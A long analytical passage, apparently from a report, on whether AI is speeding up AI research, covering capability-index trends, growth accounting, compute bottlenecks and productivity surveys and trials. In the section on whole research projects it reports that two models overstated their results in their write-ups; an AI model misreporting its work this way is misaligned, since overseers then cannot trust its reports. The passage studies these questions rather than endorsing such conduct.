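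A constant delay between finishing and releasing models moves the whole line sideways without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay makes the slope steeper. If developers cut the delay from six months to two over the course of a year, that year's releases contain sixteen months of progress, and the pace appears to rise by a third.

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gain to advances by its human researchers but gave few details. Mythos was also a new family of models, larger than Opus. Nine days later, the company released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 points above the old trend, within the margin of error. This fits with Mythos Preview being a one-time jump. But it is weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, because Opus 4.7 belonged to the smaller family and came too soon to benefit much from any research that Mythos Preview had helped with.

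Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the series includes only models that set a record. An exceptional model enters the series at once, but the ordinary models that follow it are excluded, so one lucky or unusually large model can keep the ratio high for months.

The jump was also smaller relative to the whole industry. *How good is Mythos?* estimated the model's score on the public ECI in three ways, with results between 160.4 and 161.5. These scores put the model one to two months ahead of the trend across all developers, with ranges from a month behind to four and a half months ahead. The highest estimate depended partly on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test whose solutions the model may have memorised.

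### What happened at Anthropic afterwards

If Mythos Preview had been only a one-time jump, Anthropic's later models should have followed a line parallel to the old trend. By the autumn there was enough data to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to staff and internal records, including scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia, the main result is that Anthropic's pace on its own index rose from about 15 points a year before October 2025 to about 29 since then, a slope ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

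The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one method of analysis. Across other reasonable choices of method, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Outsiders cannot redo most of the work because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

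A pace of 29 points a year instead of 15 puts Anthropic about 14 points above its old trend after a year. If Mythos Preview's 5.8 points were a permanent jump, they would account for roughly two fifths of that gap, and the rest would still mean a pace of about 23 points a year, one and a half times the old one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and reaches a similar result, finding that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. Progress accelerates both in this account and in one with a steady 29-point pace, but the two lead to different forecasts. If part of the gain was a one-time jump, extending the 29-point line wrongly assumes that the jump will recur.

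Dating the unreleased models is a separate problem. dprkay noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models but scores that differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, and took each pair to be different versions from the same training. At 29 points a year, that gap equals about three weeks of progress between models with the same date.

A threshold of two is hard to apply when measurements are this imprecise. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report described AI's effect on the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section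 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### One developer catching up

A company can speed up while the frontier advances at its usual pace. Suppose the leader goes from 150 to 165 in a year, gaining its usual 15 points. A follower that also used to gain 15 points a year goes from 140 to 165, catching up with the leader. The follower's slope ratio is 25/15, or about 1.7, while the frontier's is 1.

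When METR added other developers' models to its analysis of Anthropic's index, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Globaia reports that METR offered two possible explanations. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, some of its later gain was catching up, and 1.4 is the more accurate figure. If other companies had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks, the 2025 frontier looked higher than it was, so the gain since then was larger than it appears and 1.4 is too low.

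A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues for the first reading. OpenAI's pace about doubled in 2024, which raised the pace of the whole frontier. Anthropic had no similar speedup until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that this could be the same gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year later, rather than a new effect of AI agents helping with research. The industry as a whole did not speed up a second time to four times its original pace.

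Epoch's September data allow a rough check on public models alone. The table joins the first and last model of each period.

| Developer | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 12.9 |
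| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22.4 |

Each company did have one large break, and the breaks came a year apart. The last row is the least certain because it covers only eight months and Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A three-point error would change the row's estimated pace by more than four points a year.

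Closing the gap accounts for only part of Anthropic's gain, though. Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, the best public model at the time. Fable 5 gained 15.6 points on Sonnet 4.5, so only about a fifth of the gain was catching up with GPT-5. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation, since a company that adopts a method late can still overtake the one that used it first. But once Anthropic is in the lead, its pace is the frontier's pace, whatever the cause. If it then keeps gaining more than 20 points a year, the industry's trend will steepen too.

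### Google's steady trend

A speed-up across the whole field should also appear at Google, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google's internal capability index had risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

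Google's index could be compared with ECI or Anthropic's index only by slope ratios, not by points. Google's finding is also about whether research accelerated, which is narrower than the overall pace of progress. A slope ratio counts every gain, including those from buying more chips, but Google set aside the gains it attributed to computing power and investment. It could therefore find a model above trend and still report no acceleration of research. That conclusion may be correct, but it depends on how well Google can separate those causes, and outsiders have no access to the index.

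Argon's position is much like Mythos Preview's in April. Each was the newest model in a private series and scored above the trend line, and each developer attributed the gain to something other than AI speeding up research. One model above the line is not enough to tell a temporary gain from the start of a steeper trend. Anthropic's later models showed that there had been more than a single jump, and Google's next few models will provide the same test.

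### How soon a real acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues concluded from a simulation with a single sharp breakpoint that their method can detect rapid accelerations. Epoch AI has since cautioned that real accelerations may be more continuous. A gradual acceleration takes longer to detect because the first models after it begins are barely above the old trend line.

Epoch's September update can be used to estimate the delay for ECI. It includes a band around the 14-point trend that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. The top of the band was 5 points above the trend in June 2026, and the gap widens as the forecast extends. If the frontier had been exactly on the trend on 9 June and the pace had then doubled, the frontier would have pulled ahead of the trend by about 1.2 points a month and left the band after about five months. If the pace had tripled, the frontier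 would have left the band after a little over two months. If the pace had risen by only 30%, the frontier would have been 2.4 points above the trend at the end of the year, well inside a band that by then extends 6.4 points above it.

These delays hold only if a developer releases a record-setting model just as the frontier leaves the band, and there may be no such model for a while. Between 9 June and 13 August, no model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5, while the trend rose by 2.5 points. A fit that uses only records does not show such a stall until the next record.

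That record has since come, with Globaia listing Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Epoch's September trend would have predicted about 168 for that month, and the top of its band was also near 174. Taken at face value, the score is about what five months of doubled pace would have produced. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced on 4 November that ECI was moving to a new statistical model. Globaia's series also starts with GPT-4 at 122, while the September data had it at 126, so the November score and the September band may not be on the same scale. To find out whether the frontier has left its trend, someone has to refit every model under the new method and then wait for a few more releases after Fable 5.2.

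## Separating the contributions of computing power, algorithms and researchers

A steeper trend could come from more chips, better training methods or more researchers, and the cause affects how long the trend will last. A gain from buying chips continues only while someone pays for more of them, whereas a better method keeps working on the chips a developer already has. Anthropic and Google each named causes for their above-trend models but published little of their reasoning. Economists have long had to separate the causes of growth in national economies, and their standard tool is growth accounting.

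### Growth accounting

Economists measure how fast each input to production grew, weight each rate by the input's share of costs, and subtract the total from the growth of output. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year. Its labour force grows by 1% and makes up two thirds of costs, while its stock of machines grows by 3% and makes up the other third. The inputs account for 0.67 + 1.00 = 1.67 percentage points of growth. The remaining 1.33 points are the Solow residual, named after the economist Robert Solow, which economists usually interpret as better technology. But nobody observes the residual directly, and it includes any errors in the other figures.

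For AI, the measured input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Researchers call the remainder algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples, a developer needs a third of the compute to reach the same capability:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so the logarithms of their annual growth factors add. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. With 4.5-fold growth, compute contributes ln 4.5 = 1.50 and algorithms contribute ln 3 = 1.10, so compute accounts for 58% of the total. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, compute's share would be 40%.

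The capability index (ECI) provides a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(compute), so the recent trend of 14 points a year corresponds to a rise of 14 / 6.5 = 2.15 in ln(effective compute), or 8.6-fold growth. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew only 1.9-fold a year if training compute grew 4.5-fold, but 8.6-fold if training compute stayed flat. Both cases are hard to rule out because developers have published little about training compute since 2024. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but that spending also covers experiments and serving customers.

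### How fast algorithms improve

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to compare the training compute of models from different years that reach the same capability. A more elaborate way is to fit a statistical model relating capability to compute and release date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 for 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, and many later forecasts relied on that figure.

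Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, collects several of them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest central figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) is about running models instead of training them. It starts from the falling price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, includes only open models to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removes the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware.

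| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model | 3× |
| MIRI | Training to an already reached capability | 60× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) |

With so few models at each capability level, one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in training efficiency were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

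Distillation is a more systematic problem. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but only because the larger model already existed. Estimates of catch-up progress such as MIRI's are therefore a better guide to how quickly followers can reach an old level than to how quickly the frontier moves. The statistical approach has a different weakness, because it assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. According to Epoch's essay, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

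Much of the remainder may also come from sources other than better algorithms. Developers spend billions of dollars on better training data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and none of that spending counts as training compute. Any resulting gains are therefore counted as algorithmic progress, which, like the Solow residual, includes everything that wasn't measured separately.

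### Whether the gains depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to estimate total algorithmic progress from the contributions of individual innovations. They trained small language models with and without each one and measured how much compute it saved. Most innovations cut compute by less than half. The move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind most current language models, saved much more, even at the small scales they could test. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one.

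The advantage thus grew with scale, reaching 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain since 2012 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated. The first two factors make up 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale.

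This undermines growth accounting, which assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals compute times the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. Suppose algorithm quality is fixed at 1,000 and a developer raises compute from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Growth accounting would credit compute with a tenfold gain and algorithms with another tenfold gain, although the algorithms had not changed. If the developer then stopped adding compute, the apparent algorithmic progress would stop too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that analysts of the historical record mistook the growing advantage of one improvement for a steady supply of new ones.

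The measured pace also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider Transformers that activate only part of their network for each token. As developers add compute, the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

The evidence for scale dependence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and is extrapolated over a factor of about 100,000. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the designs by 25%. But they did not test training data experimentally, and their account ends in 2023, before reasoning models. According to Epoch's essay, capabilities kept rising in the year before February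 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than old algorithms running at larger scale.

This difference matters a lot when estimating the effect of a limit on compute. Under the simple accounting, freezing training compute would leave algorithmic progress untouched, but if the gains depend on scale, a freeze would remove much of that progress as well. Josephson found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lasting limit might slow algorithmic progress less than this suggests. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected more compute each year, and under a lasting limit they would look for other kinds.

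### How research produces better algorithms

Growth accounting can show how much algorithms improved, but not how much further they would have improved with more researchers. For that, economists use an idea production function:

growth rate of A = constant × (research input)^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. Research input combines researchers' work with the compute they use for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, since two teams may try the same idea. Doubling research input doubles the growth rate of A if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as A grows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29% unless research input rises.

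Ideas get harder to find when researchers use up the easy ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helps a great deal but only once. Cunningham and colleagues recount a 2020 study in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues documented this pattern across the economy. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth took ever more research effort.

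The ratio λ/β can be estimated without knowing either exponent. If A grows at a constant rate, the gain from extra research must exactly offset the rising difficulty, so λ × growth of research input = β × growth of A. Rearranged:

λ/β = growth of A / growth of research input

A ratio of 2 means that efficiency doubles twice each time research input doubles once. Suppose that AI does all the research and that research input rises in proportion to A, because more efficient models let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so even without more chips or people, progress keeps accelerating if λ/β is above 1, and it slows if λ/β is below 1. If β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 7% when λ is 0.6 and lowers it by 7% when λ is 0.4.

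Published estimates fall on both sides of that line. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The last comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses the number of published papers as research input. Ho and Whitfill also tried OpenAI's inputs, where the natural logarithm of experiment compute grew by 1.3 a year and that of staff by 0.85. Compute made up about two thirds of research spending, so the logarithm of research input grew by about 1.15 a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, its logarithm grows by 1.10, and λ/β is 1.10 / 1.15, or 0.96. If efficiency grows tenfold, as in Epoch's later guess, λ/β is 2.

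These measures of research input are also poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from computer vision, and counting one company's staff misses what it learns from universities. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimated ratio.

Tadepalli argues that λ/β above 1 is not sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, because weak researchers, however many there are, may be unable to do a strong one's work. In his model, AI must get cheaper to run on tasks it can already do and must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. His central estimates meet both conditions, but the first only barely, with a return of 1.07 against a threshold of 1. When he varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, 49% of the simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration, though he cautions that this is not the probability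 that one will happen. Uncertainty about efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining progress in ECI points. If λ/β is 1 and each unit of effective compute adds 6.5 points, each extra point has to raise research input by 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate an increase of only about 9% per point, even using Anthropic staff's reports of a fourfold productivity gain, which are probably inflated. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the effect per point is probably rising. This conclusion depends on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. If it grew tenfold a year with the same growth in inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the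 estimated 9%.

### Combining researchers and experiments

All of this treats research input as one quantity. A developer that suddenly has millions of AI researchers still has the same chips for their experiments, and whether that holds them back depends on the elasticity of substitution. It describes how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. With equal weights and an elasticity of σ (sigma), the usual formula is:

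research input = [½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose compute and labour both start at 1, and labour quadruples while compute stays fixed. If the two are perfect substitutes, research input is the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute × labour, which gives 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, so research input is 1 / (½ + ⅛) = 1.6. As the elasticity approaches zero, extra researchers add almost nothing without more compute, and research input approaches 1.

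| Elasticity | Research input with four times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2.5 | None |
| 1 | 2.0 | None |
| 0.91 | 1.95 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 1.91 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits research input, however many AI researchers are added. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find, which is implausible. At exactly 1 there is no such limit, but Ho and Whitfill show that if compute has a weight of two thirds, λ/β has to exceed 3 instead of 1 for progress to keep accelerating. With their figures for OpenAI's inputs, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow more than thirtyfold a year.

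### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first version compares compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Chips got much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies shifted heavily towards chips. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so if the relative price of compute halved, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and researchers are good substitutes.

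Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about larger models. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily substitute researchers for experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

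The data contain only 27 observations, one per company and year. Compute, model size and relative wages mostly rose together, so no company provides a case in which one changed while the others stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and in the second version training compute helps determine both sides of the equation. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

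An error in the ratio of research compute to training compute would matter little if the ratio never changed, but one third may be far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute.

### The dispute over a compute bottleneck

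Computing power could be a bottleneck in AI research because many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. Epoch AI, in an argument quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that caps research at about six times its present speed, even with unlimited AI researchers. Progress would then slow down as ideas kept getting harder to find.

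Forethought, a research organisation, replies that manufacturing is a poor guide. In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, while automated research would change it by many powers of ten. These studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, companies reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful, and estimates are closer to 1. AI researchers might reorganise in days, by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early or turning to methods that need little compute.

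More efficient algorithms also let experiments run with less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This may not help with near-frontier experiments, which get larger as frontier training runs do. But Forethought argues that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down even though these experiments have become scarcer, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips for a decade.

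The evidence that algorithmic progress stayed steady is weaker than it looks. It comes from growth accounting, which treats any improvement that the other inputs don't explain as algorithmic progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that remainder came from running a few older inventions at larger scale, so the discovery of new algorithms could have slowed without showing up in the figures.

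Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which would let research speed up at least tenfold before compute became a serious constraint. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Ho leans towards strong bottlenecks in his essay for Epoch, but puts the chance of similarly fast software progress at about 15%. That falls within Forethought's range, so the two disagree more about how much compute limits research than about the odds of such fast progress.

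Experiments could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey, which would be cheaper, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. However, if staff and compute have equal weights, doubling staff raises research input by 41% when the elasticity of substitution between them is 1 and by 33% when it is 0.5, and few managers could distinguish between those gains. Asking about ten times the staff would work better, because research input would be multiplied by 3.2 at an elasticity of 1 and by 1.8 at 0.5.

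## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

AI models now do some of the work of AI research. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs as a result. Nobody can observe it directly, because no leading developer still works without AI and could serve as a comparison. Companies publish figures that are easier to collect, such as the share of their code that AI writes, but some of these are poor measures of the multiplier.

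### Code, and who steers it

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster people work. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now writes 80% of its code. If the people still write 100 lines, the team produces 500. If the team still produces 100 lines in all, the people write only 20 of them, and any gain depends on what they do with the time they save. Between April and September 2026, the proportion of Google's code changes that were at least about three-quarters AI's work rose from 44% to 91%, yet Google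 found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole.

Changes that AI makes without human steering are more informative, because they free somebody's time. About 88% of Google's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, so roughly 12% did not. But a corrected typo and a redesigned training system each count as one change, and the human part of a change could be one sentence or a day's work. In a similar measurement by Anthropic, 76% of sessions on its most open-ended programming tasks succeeded without corrections in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

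Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the increase would imply for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and the elasticity of substitution between code and their other work is 1, then producing eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else would multiply their output by √8, or about 2.83.

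The answer hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If code were a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding as AI sped it up, and would put the hours they saved into the other work. They could then have produced eight times as much only if AI had made coding at least 23 times faster.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for the central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the researcher's gain to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also nearly worthless, because nobody would have written it by hand, the gain is 1.5. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree.

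### Time saved, and what staff believe

Estimates of time saved don't depend on counting lines of code. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took about two hours to find an obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken two to three days. In another, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. These are showcase examples, so they don't indicate the average time saved. Claude also didn't save Anthropic four years of research in the second example, because nobody would have spent that long on those fixes.

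In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

When Anthropic first published the fourfold figure, in the model's system card, it gave few details. It added that doubling overall progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Ryan Greenblatt objected to both statements in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He pointed out that "productivity uplift" could mean several things:

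- Serial labour acceleration: AI is as useful as having every employee work faster at everything, meetings and thinking included.
- Parallel labour acceleration: AI is as useful as having more employees of the same quality. This is worth much less for the same number, because extra people have to coordinate.
- Current work acceleration: last week's work would have taken that many times longer without AI.
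- The fraction of work that AI does, which is hard to convert into any of the others.

The gap between these can be large. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day on an experiment, where AI is no help, and four hours using AI to build charts and tools that would take 36 hours by hand. Repeating the day's work without AI would take 40 hours, so current work acceleration is fivefold. But without AI, the researcher would have spent all eight hours on the experiment. If the charts and tools are worth as much as six more hours of experimenting, the day with AI is worth ten hours of experimenting instead of eight, and the real gain is 25%. Anthropic's question about projects that staff would have done anyway should reduce this problem but can't remove it, because people also do more within a project when the extra work takes little time.

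Greenblatt's own guess for serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55 times. If he had believed the acceleration was truly fourfold, he would have cut his median forecast of the time until coding is fully automated from four years to about 1.3 years.

Staff can also be wrong about their own speed. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Brinsa recounts that by October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put their speed-up from the best internal model at 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

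### Randomised trials

The doubt about self-assessment comes mainly from METR's own trial. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

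Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown itself is little evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now. The developers' misjudgement may still matter, although Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than they had.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges extended to a 9% slowdown. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. AI would presumably have helped a lot with those tasks, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which makes the hours spent on any one task hard to define.

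Even with willing participants, a trial like this measures only how long programming tasks take, not whether the tasks were worth doing or whether finishing them sooner leads to better models.

### Whole research projects

A more direct approach is to give AI a research problem and see whether it makes an advance, as Epoch AI did in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence that they could have invented it.

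In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate that work.

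Anthropic got a much better result in April 2026. Its agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed between weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

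The human comparison probably explains part of the contrast. Anthropic's agents competed with one week of work by two people, while Epoch's competed with a published method that had already succeeded after many other ideas had failed. AI also does very well when the goal is fixed and the computer can score each attempt. For example, Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the training code for a small model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and less than a year later Mythos Preview reached about 52 times.

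Tests of whole projects come closest to measuring progress itself, because the AI either produces a better method or doesn't. But they leave out people working with AI, which is how companies do research. A developer could have a multiplier well above 1 even if AI alone never completed a project. Anthropic may be an example. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, at a time when METR also thought AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration.

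### From faster coding to faster progress

To get from any of these measures to the multiplier, researchers have to assume how labour turns into progress. Take a claim that AI lets researchers write code in half the time. If coding used to fill half their day, the same work now takes three quarters of a day:

researcher speed = 1 / (0.5 / 2 + 0.5) = 1.33

Experiments still have to wait for chips. Greenblatt raises researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and the compute for experiments to the power 0.45. If AI doesn't change the amount of compute:

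algorithmic progress = 1.33^0.55 = 1.17

He also assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, which faster researchers don't affect:

total progress = ⅔ × 1.17 + ⅓ = 1.11

Doubling the speed of coding therefore raises the pace of progress by only about 11%. The table shows the last two steps applied to the other estimates.

| Starting point | Researcher speed | Algorithmic progress | Total progress |
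|---|---|---|---|
| Coding takes half as long | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa's estimate from code output | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.92 | 2.95 |

The last two rows assume that the polled staff meant serial labour acceleration, which they may not have. The total depends almost as much on the exponent. Greenblatt also finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those a fourfold acceleration of labour gives a total of 1.3 or 2.1. The same poll result could therefore be far below Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace or slightly above it.

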